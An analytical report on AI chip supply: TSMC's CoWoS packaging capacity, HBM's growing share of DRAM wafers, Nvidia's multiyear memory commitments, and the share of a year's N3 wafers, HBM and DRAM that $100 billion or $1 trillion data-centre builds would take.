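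Nvidia's early orders mainly changed which AI companies got chips, since using a wafer for Nvidia's Rubin instead of Google's TPU does not increase the number of wafers available to AI. The orders may have indirectly increased the total, because firm orders encourage TSMC to build more capacity. Nvidia still makes commitments far ahead, and Hardwareluxx reports that the company's obligations for supplies and capacity come to $203 billion for the fiscal year ending in January 2028 alone.

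TSMC also checks whether its customers will be able to use the chips they order. UDN's *台積電法說會／全年美元營收估增44% AI 需求強勁、2奈米加速放量* (2026) reports that it has sent teams to the United States to look at data centre construction and power supply. According to Patel, TSMC also checked which customers had secured circuit boards and memory, and found that Nvidia had most of the memory. That would have strengthened Nvidia's claim to the wafers.

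## How far do packaging and memory limit accelerator supply?

Making more processors increases the supply of accelerators only if there is enough packaging and memory for them. In 2025, AI chips used about 90% of the world's supply of CoWoS packaging and of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), but only about 10% of its advanced logic wafers. TSMC had to build almost all of its CoWoS lines from scratch because few other products use them, while memory makers could make HBM from wafers meant for phones and PCs, which left less memory for other buyers.

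### How CoWoS works

TSMC starts with a wafer of interposers, which have dense wiring and vertical connections running through them but no processors. It places finished processor dies and HBM stacks on the wafer and attaches them with thousands of tiny solder bumps. TSMC then cuts the wafer into packages and mounts each one on a substrate, a small organic circuit board that spreads the connections far enough apart for an ordinary server board. Nvidia's Blackwell uses a version whose interposer is mostly organic material, with small pieces of silicon where the wiring has to be densest.

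When analysts give CoWoS capacity in wafers, they mean these interposer wafers, so their figures cannot be added to counts of processor wafers.

Phone processors exchange much less data with their memory, so phone makers use cheaper packaging with fewer connections. Before the AI boom, CoWoS served small markets such as supercomputers and network equipment. At the end of 2023, TSMC shipped about a million wafers a month but could process only about 15,000 CoWoS wafers. An AI company could not have gained much by outbidding the other users of CoWoS, because there were so few of them.

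### From 15,000 wafers a month to 200,000

Epoch AI has collected analysts' figures for CoWoS capacity up to the end of 2026. Information about later plans comes mostly from trade-press reports that cite unnamed suppliers. Chen's *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027* (2026) relays "market chatter". Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase* cites industry estimates collected by TrendForce, and Asianet Newsable's *Nvidia, Chipmakers Face Higher Costs* (2026) cites Taiwan's China Times. AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (2026) takes its figures from the Taiwanese site TechNews. TecnoAndroid's *TSMC CoWoS* (2026) gives the same figures and credits the Taiwanese press, so the two are probably not independent.

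| Year | CoWoS wafers a month | Estimate from |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2023 | 13,000–16,000 | Epoch AI |
| End of 2024 | 35,000–40,000 | Epoch AI |
| End of 2025 | 65,000–75,000 | Epoch AI |
| End of 2026 | 90,000–110,000 | Epoch AI |
| 2026 | over 106,000 | Tom's Hardware |
| 2026 | over 130,000 | Asianet Newsable |
| End of 2026 | 130,000 | AsiaAI.FYI |
| 2027 | at least 200,000 | Chen, Asianet Newsable |
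| 2027 | 227,000 (target) | Tom's Hardware |
| 2028 | 260,000 | AsiaAI.FYI |

The estimates for 2026 may differ partly because some are averages for the whole year and others are for its last month. If capacity rose steadily from 70,000 at the end of 2025 to 130,000 a year later, the average for 2026 would be 100,000, close to the 106,000 in Tom's Hardware. The 227,000 for 2027 makes more sense as a year-end target than as an average. To average 227,000, capacity would have to rise from 130,000 to about 324,000 by the end of that year, well above the 260,000 that TechNews expects for 2028.

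Packaging capacity grew almost fivefold in the two years to the end of 2025, using the midpoints of Epoch AI's ranges, while TSMC's total wafer shipments grew by only 25% between 2023 and 2025. Packaging can expand faster because the lines do not need EUV machines and can go in a simpler building than a leading-edge fab. Chen says packaging equipment takes seven to nine months or more to arrive, while Patel says a whole fab takes two to three years. Tom's Hardware reports that packaging equipment used to arrive in three to six months, and that TSMC has stopped bargaining for discounts to get its equipment on time.

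### Larger packages use up the gain

The number of accelerators TSMC can package grows more slowly than its packaging capacity in wafers, because each new generation needs a larger interposer. Capacity's *TSMC's $1.5tn chip forecast signals decade of pressure* (2026) reports that TSMC now produces interposers 5.5 times the reticle limit of 26 by 33 mm. TSMC plans to reach 14 times the limit in 2028, enough for about ten large processor dies and twenty HBM stacks.

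Large rectangles waste space at the edge of a round wafer. The table shows how many square interposers fit on a disc 294 mm across. The sizes of the two smaller packages are approximate.

| Interposer size | Contents | Packages per wafer | Wafer area used |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 reticles | One processor die and six HBM stacks, as in Hopper | 31 | 78% |
| 3.3 reticles | Two processor dies and eight HBM stacks, as in Blackwell | 17 | 71% |
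| 5.5 reticles | Largest size in 2026 | 10 | 70% |
| 14 reticles | About ten processor dies and twenty HBM stacks | 2, or 3 if oblong | 35–53% |

If every customer had moved from Hopper-sized to Blackwell-sized packages between 2023 and 2025, the fivefold increase in wafers would have produced only 2.6 times as many accelerators. The number of packaged processor dies would still have risen more than fivefold, because each Blackwell contains two. With 14-reticle packages, a wafer would hold 20 to 30 processor dies, compared with 31 with Hopper-sized packages. Larger packages therefore reduce the number of accelerators per wafer far more than the amount of computation.

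Larger packages are also riskier to assemble, because they have more parts that can fail. If 99.8% of attachments succeed, a package with ten parts, such as Blackwell, succeeds 98% of the time, but one with thirty parts succeeds only 94% of the time. Chen (2026) reports in *TSMC CoWoS yields top 98% as capacity expands* that TSMC's current yields are above 98%. Packaging therefore wastes little capacity today, but designers would lose much more with each failed 14-reticle package.

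Testing can also limit supply, because newer accelerators take longer to test. According to Tom's Hardware, a Blackwell takes three to four times as long to test as a Hopper, and a Rubin could take up to seven times as long. If it takes seven times as long, a plant with enough testers for 700,000 Hoppers a month could test only 100,000 Rubins. TSMC's CoWoS capacity and yield figures would not show this limit.

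### Can other companies do the packaging?

TSMC's customers have begun to send some packaging work to other companies, including Amkor and SPIL, two of the largest packaging and testing specialists. According to Hardwareluxx, Nvidia has agreements worth almost $3 billion with Amkor and is investing billions more at SPIL. TSMC also outsources parts of the process. Tom's Hardware reports that GlobalFoundries has a five-year, $2 billion contract to make CoWoS interposers in the United States, but production won't begin to increase substantially until the first half of 2028.

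Intel's alternative process, EMIB-T, replaces the large interposer with small silicon bridges inside the substrate, each connecting two neighbouring chips. According to TecnoAndroid, it is well suited to custom accelerators such as Google's and Amazon's. Taiwanese analysts cited by TecnoAndroid expect Intel to have the equivalent of 15,000 to 20,000 CoWoS wafers a month in 2027 and 40,000 to 45,000 in 2028. That would be 7 to 10% of TSMC's planned capacity in 2027 and about 16% in 2028. A designer cannot simply move a finished CoWoS product to Intel, because the wiring between the chips is different.

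These alternatives do little to reduce the dependence on Taiwan in the near term. Taiwanese companies had 77% of the market for packaging data-centre AI chips in 2024, or 90% excluding HBM assembly, which mostly takes place in South Korea. I-Connect007's *Advanced Packaging Key to AI Chip Performance as Moore's Law Slows* (2025) attributes these estimates to Tony Huang, an analyst at the market research firm DIGITIMES, who expects the share to stay near 70% in 2030. TSMC already makes advanced chips in Arizona but flies the wafers to Taiwan for packaging. Capacity reports that TSMC aims to offer CoWoS in Arizona before 2029.

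Substrates could also limit production. Accelerators use substrates containing layers of an insulating film called ABF, and larger packages need larger substrates. On 17 November 2026, NVIDIA (2026) announced that the Taiwanese supplier Kinsus would expand its substrate capacity dedicated to Nvidia by more than 3.5 times. Kinsus expects to begin production in the second half of 2027 and to have the additional capacity by the third quarter of 2028. Nvidia made a similar agreement with Samsung Electro-Mechanics. Nvidia would be unlikely to reserve so much capacity so early if it expected substrates to be plentiful, but this does not mean that a substrate shortage was limiting accelerator production in 2026.

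### Why HBM uses so much wafer area

Manufacturers had to invest in new packaging lines, but HBM begins as ordinary DRAM. A memory fab prints DRAM chips on a wafer, etches vertical holes through them and fills the holes with metal. It then grinds the chips thin, stacks eight, twelve or more of them on a control chip, and connects the layers through the holes. Most of the machines are the same ones used to make phone or PC memory. A manufacturer can therefore make more HBM on existing DRAM lines if it adds the equipment for making the holes, stacking the chips and testing them.

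In 2024, Micron told investors that a gigabyte of HBM3E, the memory generation used in Blackwell, took about three times the wafer area of a gigabyte of DDR5, the standard memory in PCs and servers. It expected a higher ratio for HBM4, the next generation.

The vertical connections and the very wide data interface take up space that would otherwise store data, so each HBM chip is larger than a DDR5 chip with the same capacity. More chips are also lost in production. If each layer of a twelve-layer stack has a 99% chance of surviving assembly, the whole stack has a chance of only 89% (0.99¹²), and one bad layer can ruin the other eleven. Suppose that an HBM chip needs twice the area per gigabyte, and that 60% of the chips end up in working stacks, while 90% of DDR5 chips work:

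wafer area ratio = 2 × (0.90 / 0.60) = 3

The inputs are illustrative, but they show how a manufacturer can reach Micron's ratio without any single loss being extreme.

Nvidia's B300 carries 288 GB of HBM. If HBM takes three times as much wafer area per gigabyte as ordinary DRAM, the same wafer area could have produced 864 GB of ordinary DRAM, enough for 108 phones with 8 GB each.

### How much memory has moved to AI?

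The HBM market was worth about $18 billion in 2024 and $35 billion in 2025, according to Micron figures used by Epoch AI. Epoch AI's quarterly estimates rise from $2.5 billion at the start of 2024 to $11.2 billion at the end of 2025, with one dip in the first quarter of 2025. Because Epoch AI derives the quarterly figures from analysts' estimates of each supplier's market share, it is less confident in them than in the annual totals.

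To convert these sales into wafers, one needs a price per gigabyte. Epoch AI's component cost of $3,480 for an H200 gives an upper limit. After subtracting the processor, at most $3,140 remains for 141 GB of memory, the packaging and everything else, so the memory cost no more than about $22 a gigabyte. If memory made up about 63% of the remainder, it cost about $14. At those prices:

HBM made in 2025 ≈ $35 billion / ($14 to $22) ≈ 1.6 to 2.5 billion gigabytes

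equivalent ordinary DRAM ≈ 3 × (1.6 to 2.5) ≈ 4.8 to 7.5 billion gigabytes

If we assume the world made about 35 billion gigabytes of DRAM of all kinds that year, HBM accounted for 5 to 7% of the gigabytes but 13 to 19% of the wafers. HBM's share of wafers was higher at SK Hynix, the leading HBM maker. According to Epoch AI, HBM brought in about 30% of the company's DRAM revenue in the third quarter of 2024 and 40% in the fourth. If a wafer of HBM earned one to two times as much as a wafer of ordinary DRAM, HBM used 25 to 40% of the company's DRAM wafers in the fourth quarter.

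The growth in HBM sales from 2024 to 2025 is a more direct measure of the recent shift. Sales rose by $17 billion, or 0.8 to 1.2 billion gigabytes at the same prices. The same wafers could have produced 2.3 to 3.6 billion gigabytes of ordinary memory, enough for 290 to 450 million phones with 8 GB each. Not all of that memory would otherwise have gone into phones and PCs, and memory makers also added some capacity and restarted lines they had idled during the 2023 slump. But a one-year change of this size is large enough to cause a shortage.

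AI servers also need memory other than HBM. Their ordinary processors use DDR5, and Nvidia's Vera CPU uses LPDDR, the low-power DRAM found in phones. Each gigabyte of LPDDR in an AI server can therefore leave one gigabyte less for phones.

### What happened to other buyers

Memory prices rise steeply in a shortage because device makers cannot easily do without memory. If a 10% price increase reduced purchases by only 1%, the price would have to rise by about 60% to close a 5% gap between supply and demand. These numbers are invented, but the same effect could allow HBM to disrupt the whole memory market while using less than a fifth of the wafers.

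In August 2026, Colette Kress, then Nvidia's chief financial officer, described "extreme pricing conditions in memory" and said prices had risen more than the company expected and were "headed even higher into next year". In NVIDIA's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), she also attributed much of the scarcity to AI construction. Nvidia had an interest in presenting the shortage as a sign of strong demand, but it was also explaining to investors why its profit margin would fall.

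That fall in gross margin, from 74.8% to between 71 and 72% within one quarter, means production would cost about 28.5 cents for each dollar of sales instead of 25.2 cents, an increase of 13%. On the $130 billion of revenue that Nvidia forecasts for the quarter to January 2027, the difference is about $4.3 billion. Other components' prices have also risen, so memory accounts for only part of that amount.

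Consumer products have much lower margins, so their makers are less able to absorb higher costs. Asianet Newsable reports that Apple has raised iPhone and MacBook prices amid rising memory costs. Makers of cheaper phones face a harder choice, because memory makes up a larger share of what their phones cost. These low margins and rising costs explain the low double-digit fall in phone sales that Chiam and colleagues forecast in March 2026, as well as the reported cuts to Nvidia's own gaming cards.

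Some memory is no longer sold in shops. In December 2025, Micron announced that it would close Crucial, its consumer memory and storage brand, to supply larger customers in faster-growing markets. It also reportedly decided to end production of 2 GB graphics memory chips in September 2026. These decisions left PC buyers and graphics-card makers with fewer suppliers.

High prices for ordinary memory also limit the shift to HBM. If a wafer yields a third as many gigabytes of HBM as of DDR5, HBM sold at $14 a gigabyte brings in as much per wafer as DDR5 sold at about $4.70. Above that DDR5 price, manufacturers earn more by making DDR5, even before counting the cost of stacking HBM, so HBM buyers have to pay more to keep the wafers. The phone memory shortage that AI created therefore raises the cost of accelerators, which gives their designers a reason to sign contracts lasting several years.

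### Nvidia's $390 billion of commitments

Nvidia has signed far more of these contracts than it had a year ago. Tom's Hardware gives its commitments to buy supplies and capacity at the end of each quarter of fiscal 2027, the year ending in January 2027:

| End of quarter | Commitments | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | $119 billion | |
| July 2026 | $279 billion | $160 billion |
| October 2026 | $390 billion | $111 billion |

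Jon Peddie Research quotes Kress as saying that the increase to $279 billion was "primarily for memory procurement", and Nvidia gave multiyear memory purchases as the main reason for the next increase too. If memory made up more than half of each increase, Nvidia committed at least $135 billion to it in six months. That is almost four times the value of all the HBM sold in 2025, although the contracts span several years, reflect higher prices and probably include other types of memory.

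*엔비디아, 공급망 확보 약정 386조원…"주로 메모리 조달* (정, 2026) attributes Nvidia's supply commitments mainly to long-term contracts with Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron, the three companies that make HBM.

#### What Nvidia has to buy

Nvidia expects $69 billion of the commitments to fall due by the end of January 2027, $203 billion in fiscal 2028, $92 billion in fiscal 2029 and $26 billion later. The sum for fiscal 2028 is close to the entire cost of what Nvidia plans to sell that year. Its revenue for fiscal 2027 should be about $424 billion, counting its forecast for the last quarter and an estimate of $82 billion for the first. It expects 75% growth and a gross margin of 72 to 73%:

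revenue in fiscal 2028 ≈ 1.75 × $424 billion ≈ $742 billion

cost of production ≈ (0.27 to 0.28) × $742 billion ≈ $200 to $208 billion

Nvidia has therefore already committed to spending about as much on components and manufacturing as its forecast requires. The comparison is rough, because some of the money may pay for capacity or for parts that Nvidia will use the following year. Nvidia is probably building up stock, since the $69 billion due by January is almost twice the $37 billion that one quarter's production should cost. Its inventory had already risen from $21.4 billion in January 2026 to $32 billion in July.

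If customers bought 20% less than forecast in fiscal 2028, Nvidia would have about $40 billion of unneeded components. It could store the memory, delay deliveries or sell the surplus, depending on the contracts. The risk is greatest if Nvidia has agreed to fixed prices, because memory prices fall sharply when a shortage ends, but they would protect Nvidia if the shortage continued. Contracts that fix only the quantity would guarantee supply but leave Nvidia exposed to further price rises.

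#### What remains for other designers

Until memory makers open new fabs, more memory for Nvidia means less for other buyers. Kress has said that Nvidia could make advance payments or give other financial help to suppliers that expand.

Micron's chief executive said in September 2026 that customers had already contracted more than 75% of the next year's output, according to finanzen.at's *Nvidia Is Reserving Memory Years Ahead. Here's What That Means for Micron* (2026). A designer without a contract would have to compete with phone, PC and server makers for the rest. But the 75% covers all of Micron's customers, which may well include Google, AMD or Amazon, so we can't tell from it how much of Micron's HBM is reserved for Nvidia.

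A company that cannot get enough memory for its own accelerators may buy Nvidia's instead. Amazon, which designs the Trainium chip, agreed in August 2026 to install another 2 million Nvidia GPUs by mid-2028, though this may simply be because its customers want Nvidia's chips. Nvidia's contracts still allow it to offer finished accelerators when a rival has a design, and perhaps even the processors, but no memory.

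### Which input ran out first, and when?

Packaging limited accelerator supply in 2023. In September of that year, Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, said that the shortage was in CoWoS capacity, not AI chips, and that TSMC could meet about 80% of demand. He expected the shortage to last about 18 months. That was roughly right, since Epoch AI considers packaging the main bottleneck until early 2025. It considers memory the main bottleneck later that year, by which time TSMC had almost doubled its CoWoS capacity again.

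The evidence for 2026 is less clear, because several inputs were short at once. In March, Patel named logic, memory and power as the three large bottlenecks, while Chiam and colleagues expected TSMC to run its N3 lines above rated capacity in the second half of the year. In July, TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, still called CoWoS capacity "extremely tight" (Wang, *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion*, 2026). Three months later, TSMC said that demand for CoWoS remained strong and that it would work with customers to ensure they had enough (Focus Taiwan, *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged*, 2026).

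| Period | Input most likely to be binding | Main evidence | Other candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 to early 2025 | CoWoS | TSMC's statement on unmet demand; Epoch AI's usage shares | HBM |
| Later in 2025 | HBM | Epoch AI's usage shares | CoWoS |
| First half of 2026 | HBM, with N3 close behind | Memory prices; full N3 lines | CoWoS, data centres and power |
| Late 2026 | HBM or N3, depending on the designer | Nvidia's memory contracts; N3 capacity sold out | CoWoS, substrates and testing |

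In August, an analyst asked Nvidia which constraint kept its forecast growth at 70% when its customers' plans pointed to 100%. Jensen Huang, then its chief executive, spoke of the supply chain in general and of the need to secure land, power and buildings years ahead, which did not settle the question. On those figures, Nvidia could supply 85% of what its customers wanted (1.7 / 2.0), and slightly more after it raised the forecast to 75% in November. Some customers may be asking for more than they need.

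AsiaAI.FYI expects CoWoS to remain a significant bottleneck until at least 2028. TSMC has not confirmed a reported plan to raise CoWoS prices by 10 to 20%, but the report also suggests that capacity is still scarce. Server CPUs and custom AI chips now compete with GPUs for the same lines. But TSMC plans to expand CoWoS capacity by more than half in 2027, adding at least 70,000 wafers a month, and neither HBM nor N3 supply is likely to grow as fast. CoWoS is therefore the least likely of the three to limit accelerator supply for long.

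Comparing prices exaggerates how much scarcer memory is than TSMC's advanced wafers. Memory makers let their prices follow the market, while TSMC charges less than a shortage would allow because it wants to keep its customers for decades. Tom's Hardware reports that TSMC may raise prices for advanced wafers by 5 to 10% in 2027. That is small compared with the increase in memory prices, which makes memory appear to be the scarcest input, but TSMC could raise prices that little even during a severe shortage.

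However, AI companies could still redirect much more memory capacity than N3 capacity. If HBM used 13 to 19% of DRAM wafers in 2025, memory makers could in principle multiply its output by five to eight by giving up all other memory. The same shift on N3 would multiply AI chip output by at most 1.7. AI companies can take memory from phones and PCs if they pay enough and suppliers install the stacking equipment. Memory was probably harder to obtain than N3 capacity at short notice in late 2026, especially for a designer without a contract, but over the next few years N3 and its successors are more likely to limit the total number of accelerators.

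## What would a hundred-billion-dollar build take from the supply chain?

Patel estimates that a gigawatt of capacity built with Nvidia's Rubin chips costs about $50 billion and takes 55,000 N3 wafers, 6,000 N5 wafers and 170,000 DRAM wafers. A $100 billion build would therefore be a two-gigawatt cluster using 110,000 N3 wafers, about 6% of a year's output if TSMC makes 150,000 a month. The price and wafer counts all come from one firm, SemiAnalysis, but figures from banks, manufacturers and Epoch AI offer some checks.

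### The price of a gigawatt

Mujtaba's *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt* reports that Young Liu, the chairman of Foxconn (Hon Hai), which assembles Nvidia's servers, puts the cost of a one-gigawatt Vera Rubin data center at up to $47 billion. He counts 3,557 racks per gigawatt at $9.1 million each. That rack price may not be an independent estimate, since Zafar's *Bernstein Warns NVIDIA’s Vera Rubin Racks Will Hit $9.1 Million* attributes the same figure to the investment bank Bernstein. Morgan Stanley's estimate is lower, at $7.8 million per rack, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's memory costs soar 485%, latest AI systems now cost $7.8 million*, but that is still almost twice the price of a Blackwell rack.

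Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* offers a check from outside the server industry. It estimates that a gigawatt of server power typically costs $44 billion, of which $30 billion pays for computing hardware. The other $14 billion pays for the building, land, labour, and electrical and cooling equipment. These estimates are not specific to Rubin, but the building should cost about the same whichever chips go into it. Adding Epoch AI's $14 billion to 3,557 Rubin racks gives:

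cost per gigawatt ≈ 3,557 × ($7.8 to $9.1 million) + $14 billion ≈ $42 to $46 billion

This is somewhat below Patel's $50 billion, possibly because it leaves out part of the network between the racks.

Older estimates were further apart. *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025), an Investing.com article, reports that Bernstein put a gigawatt of Blackwell capacity at $35 billion, while Nvidia had told investors $50 billion to $60 billion. Bernstein thought Nvidia was probably looking ahead to later generations of chips. Other estimates for Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, have come close to the bottom of Nvidia's range.

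Some of the disagreement comes from whether people count only the power used by the servers or the power of the whole facility, which includes cooling and electrical losses. Epoch AI puts the price at $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, or around $30 billion per gigawatt of facility power. At those prices, $100 billion buys a cluster whose servers use 2.3 gigawatts and whose whole facility uses 3.3 gigawatts.

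If the true price is between $42 billion and $60 billion per gigawatt, $100 billion buys 1.7 to 2.4 gigawatts and uses 92,000 to 131,000 N3 wafers. The higher the price, the fewer wafers a $100 billion build needs. Nvidia plans to raise its prices in the year to January 2028, so a cluster ordered then for $100 billion may need fewer wafers than one ordered in 2026.

Rental prices are consistent with these construction costs. In its model of a one-gigawatt Blackwell site, Epoch AI sets the annual capital cost at 24% of the price of servers and networking plus 13% of the price of the facility, which covers depreciation and a return on investment. For a Rubin site at the prices above, this comes to between $8.5 billion and $9.7 billion a year. Electricity adds about $0.6 billion on Epoch AI's assumptions, or $1.3 billion according to Liu, bringing the total to between $9 billion and $11 billion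 a year.

Patel puts the yearly cost of compute at $10 billion to $15 billion per gigawatt in *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world’s compute by 2028*, a later interview with Dwarkesh Patel. That is slightly more than the owner's estimated costs. But Epoch AI calculates that even its Blackwell site would cost about $13 billion a year, instead of $8.5 billion, if servers lasted only three years.

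### Where the money goes

Each Vera Rubin rack contains 72 Rubin GPUs and 36 Vera CPUs, according to NVIDIA. Morgan Stanley expects NVIDIA to charge $55,000 per GPU and $5,000 per CPU. Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA’s Vera Rubin AI rack may cost $7.8 million* reports an estimated memory cost of just over $2 million per rack, up from about $374,000 in the previous generation. The table combines these figures with Liu's rack count and total cost.

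| Part | Per rack | Per gigawatt | Share of $47 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPUs | $3.96 million | $14.1 billion | 30% |
| Memory | $2.0 million | $7.1 billion | 15% |
| CPUs | $0.18 million | $0.6 billion | 1% |
| Networking, circuit boards, cooling and assembly (the remainder of $7.8 million) | $1.66 million | $5.9 billion | 13% |
| Difference between the two rack prices | $1.3 million | $4.6 billion | 10% |
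| Building, power and everything else outside the racks | | $14.6 billion | 31% |

The split between GPUs and memory is uncertain. Nvidia sells GPUs with HBM attached, so the $55,000 may include some of the memory that the next row counts again. If so, networking and other rack parts cost more than the table shows. The $14.6 billion outside the racks is close to Epoch AI's $14 billion, although Liu's total may also include network equipment that connects the racks.

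N3 wafers account for only about 3% of the cost of a gigawatt. At the $25,000 to $30,000 per wafer that TSMC's late-2026 results imply, 55,000 wafers cost $1.4 billion to $1.7 billion of Patel's $50 billion. If TSMC doubled the price and Nvidia passed on only the extra cost, a gigawatt would cost about 3% more. An AI company could therefore afford to pay far more for wafers than it does now, but it can't buy more than TSMC has the machines to make.

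### Accelerators, memory and packaging

Liu's 3,557 racks per gigawatt hold about 256,000 Rubins, so a two-gigawatt cluster would contain 512,000. SemiAnalysis's figures imply about 350,000 per gigawatt, or 700,000 in total. Liu's count works out to 3.9 kW per GPU, including its share of the site's power, and SemiAnalysis's to 2.8 kW. Liu may be counting more of the facility's power or leaving a larger reserve. The calculations below use both GPU counts.

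Each Rubin carries 288 GB of HBM:

HBM ≈ (512,000 to 700,000) × 288 GB ≈ 150 to 200 million gigabytes

The CPUs use more memory than the GPUs. According to Digital Citizen, a rack has 54 TB of LPDDR for its CPUs and 20.7 TB of HBM for its GPUs. Two gigawatts of these racks would need 380 to 530 million gigabytes of LPDDR, enough for 48 to 66 million phones with 8 GB each.

The number of CoWoS wafers depends on the size of the package. A wafer holds about 17 packages the size of Blackwell's, or 10 of the largest that TSMC made in 2026. Rubin probably falls within that range. With 98% of packages working:

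CoWoS wafers ≈ (512,000 to 700,000) / (0.98 × 10 to 17) ≈ 31,000 to 71,000

### Checking the wafer count

The size and yield of Rubin's dies should show whether 110,000 N3 wafers is a reasonable number. If each Rubin has two processor dies the size of an H100's, a wafer yields between 30 and 51 good ones. Assuming that packaging ruins 3% of them:

wafers for GPUs ≈ 2 × (512,000 to 700,000) / (0.97 × 30 to 51) ≈ 21,000 to 48,000

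This is less than half of Patel's total. The Vera CPUs, of which there are half as many, would add 5,000 to 12,000 wafers if each used as much silicon as one GPU die. That would leave at least 50,000 wafers unexplained.

Network chips and low yields probably account for many of them, and may also help explain SemiAnalysis's estimate of 6.4 Rubins per wafer. But Patel does not break down his total, so readers cannot confirm it from published chip sizes alone.

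Nvidia's payments to TSMC provide another test. In 2025, they came to about 11 cents for each dollar of Nvidia's sales. The GPUs and CPUs in two gigawatts would bring Nvidia about $29 billion at Morgan Stanley's prices and Liu's rack count. The complete racks would cost about $55 billion, though some of that would go to other companies. Nvidia's sales for the cluster would therefore be somewhere between the two:

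payment to TSMC ≈ 0.11 × ($29 to $55 billion) ≈ $3.2 to $6.1 billion

Subtracting $0.5 billion to $1.2 billion for packaging leaves enough to buy 75,000 to 210,000 N3 wafers at $27,000 each. Patel's 110,000 is well within this range, and the 21,000 to 48,000 for GPUs alone is below it. This is a rough check, because Nvidia earned most of its 2025 revenue from Blackwell and its payments also covered chips it had not yet sold. Still, it suggests that GPUs use only part of the N3 wafers needed for a gigawatt, and that Patel's count is not much too high.

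### How much of a year's supply?

The first table shows how the N3 share changes with TSMC's output. The last column assumes that AI gets 60% of N3 wafers, as Chiam and colleagues forecast for 2026.

| N3 wafers a month | Wafers a year | Share for $100 billion | Share of AI's N3 wafers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150,000 | 1.80 million | 6.1% | 10.2% |
| 180,000 | 2.16 million | 5.1% | 8.5% |
| 220,000 | 2.64 million | 4.2% | 6.9% |

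These shares assume that deliveries take a year. At the lowest output, a developer that wanted all the chips within three months would need 24% of the N3 wafers made in that quarter, or about 40% of those that go to AI.

Every other input can be compared in the same way. The table below uses 150,000 wafers a month for N3, TSMC's output in the third quarter of 2026 for N5, and estimated 2025 production for memory. For CoWoS, it assumes 100,000 wafers a month.

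| Input | $100 billion (2 gigawatts) | Share of a year's supply | $1 trillion (20 gigawatts) | Share of a year's supply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N3 wafers | 110,000 | 6% | 1.1 million | 61% |
| N5 wafers | 12,000 | 0.5% | 120,000 | 4–5% |
| CoWoS wafers | 31,000–71,000 | 3–6% | 310,000–710,000 | 26–59% |
| HBM | 150–200 million GB | 6–13% | 1.5–2.0 billion GB | 59–126% |
| DRAM wafers, including those for HBM | 340,000 | 2–3% | 3.4 million | 21–30% |

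The DRAM shares are calculated from gigabytes because there is no equally good estimate of how many DRAM wafers the world produces. If a gigabyte of HBM takes three times the wafer area of a gigabyte of ordinary DRAM, the HBM and LPDDR in a two-gigawatt build use as much area as 0.8 to 1.1 billion gigabytes of ordinary DRAM. World DRAM production in 2025, converted the same way, comes to 38 to 40 billion gigabytes.

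No single input would prevent a $100 billion build. The build would take a larger share of HBM than of any other input, but still no more than 13% of 2025 production. However, a buyer without contracts could fail to get 6% of a year's N3 wafers or 10% of a year's HBM at short notice, and would probably have to order from Nvidia.

### A trillion dollars

A $1 trillion build in a single year would need more than half of TSMC's N3 output at 150,000 wafers a month, and about 92% of the roughly 1.2 million N3 wafers that go to AI in 2026. It could also need more HBM than the world made in 2025, so HBM would probably run out first at that level of production.

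This could change as memory makers expand. The cluster would use 61% of N3 wafers, and it would use the same share of HBM if the world made 2.4 to 3.3 billion gigabytes a year. Production in 2025 was 1.6 to 2.5 billion gigabytes. On most combinations of these estimates, a 50% increase would be enough to reach that level, and HBM sales almost doubled from 2024 to 2025. If HBM production grew by much more than 50% while N3 output stayed the same, N3 would run out first.

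CoWoS would be a looser limit than N3, since even by the highest estimate the build would use 59% of the supply, which TSMC plans to expand by more than half in 2027. The build would not exhaust ordinary DRAM, but it would take 21 to 30% of the world's memory production, which would be far more disruptive than the shift to HBM that caused the 2026 shortage.

Twenty gigawatts of racks would also take up most of the data-centre sales that Nvidia expects in a year. Its forecasts imply revenue of about $742 billion for the year to January 2028, of which about $690 billion would come from data centres if their current 93% share holds. The racks would cost $555 billion to $647 billion, or 80 to 94% of those data-centre sales. If a single buyer took them all, 6 to 20% would remain for Nvidia's other customers.

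Adding 20 gigawatts a year is no longer extreme for the whole industry. Patel estimates that the world is adding 30 gigawatts in 2026, and expects it to add 50 in 2027 and roughly 70 in 2028. A $1 trillion build, at 20 gigawatts, would take two-thirds of the 2026 total, 40% of the 2027 total or about 29% of the 2028 total.

Patel's forecast for 2027 is hard to reconcile with his wafer count if all the new capacity uses Rubin. Fifty gigawatts would need 2.75 million N3 wafers, slightly more than TSMC's entire output at 220,000 a month. If 86% of that output goes to AI, it is enough for 41 gigawatts. Some of the remaining nine gigawatts could come from Blackwells made on 5 nm, chips made in 2026, or accelerators that need fewer N3 wafers per gigawatt. Otherwise, either the forecast or the wafer count is too high.

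A developer could spread the purchase over four years and take five gigawatts a year. That would need 275,000 N3 wafers annually, or 15% of output at the lowest rate. But the first chips would be several generations old by the time the last ones arrived.

### From four years of revenue to one quarter

When Shulman discussed a $100 billion project in 2023, that sum equalled almost four years of Nvidia's revenue. By late 2026, Nvidia's data-centre business was taking in more than $100 billion a quarter.

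This comparison is slightly unfair because the price of a cluster includes the building and power equipment, which Nvidia does not sell. The racks in a two-gigawatt Rubin cluster cost $55 billion to $65 billion. That equals about four years of Nvidia's data-centre sales at the rate of the year to January 2023, or seven or eight weeks of sales at the rate of late 2026.

However, most of those sales were still of Blackwell and other products. Tom's Hardware reports that sales of Vera Rubin, the newest generation, reached nearly $20 billion in its first quarter of production shipments. Two gigawatts of Rubin would have taken about three times that quarter's supply, so a developer that insisted on it would have had to wait.

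### Real projects of this size

Companies have announced many projects larger than two gigawatts, but they often count capacity long before any chips arrive. An announcement may refer to a letter of intent, a signed lease, or a site with permits and funding. A project doesn't use any wafers until someone orders its accelerators.

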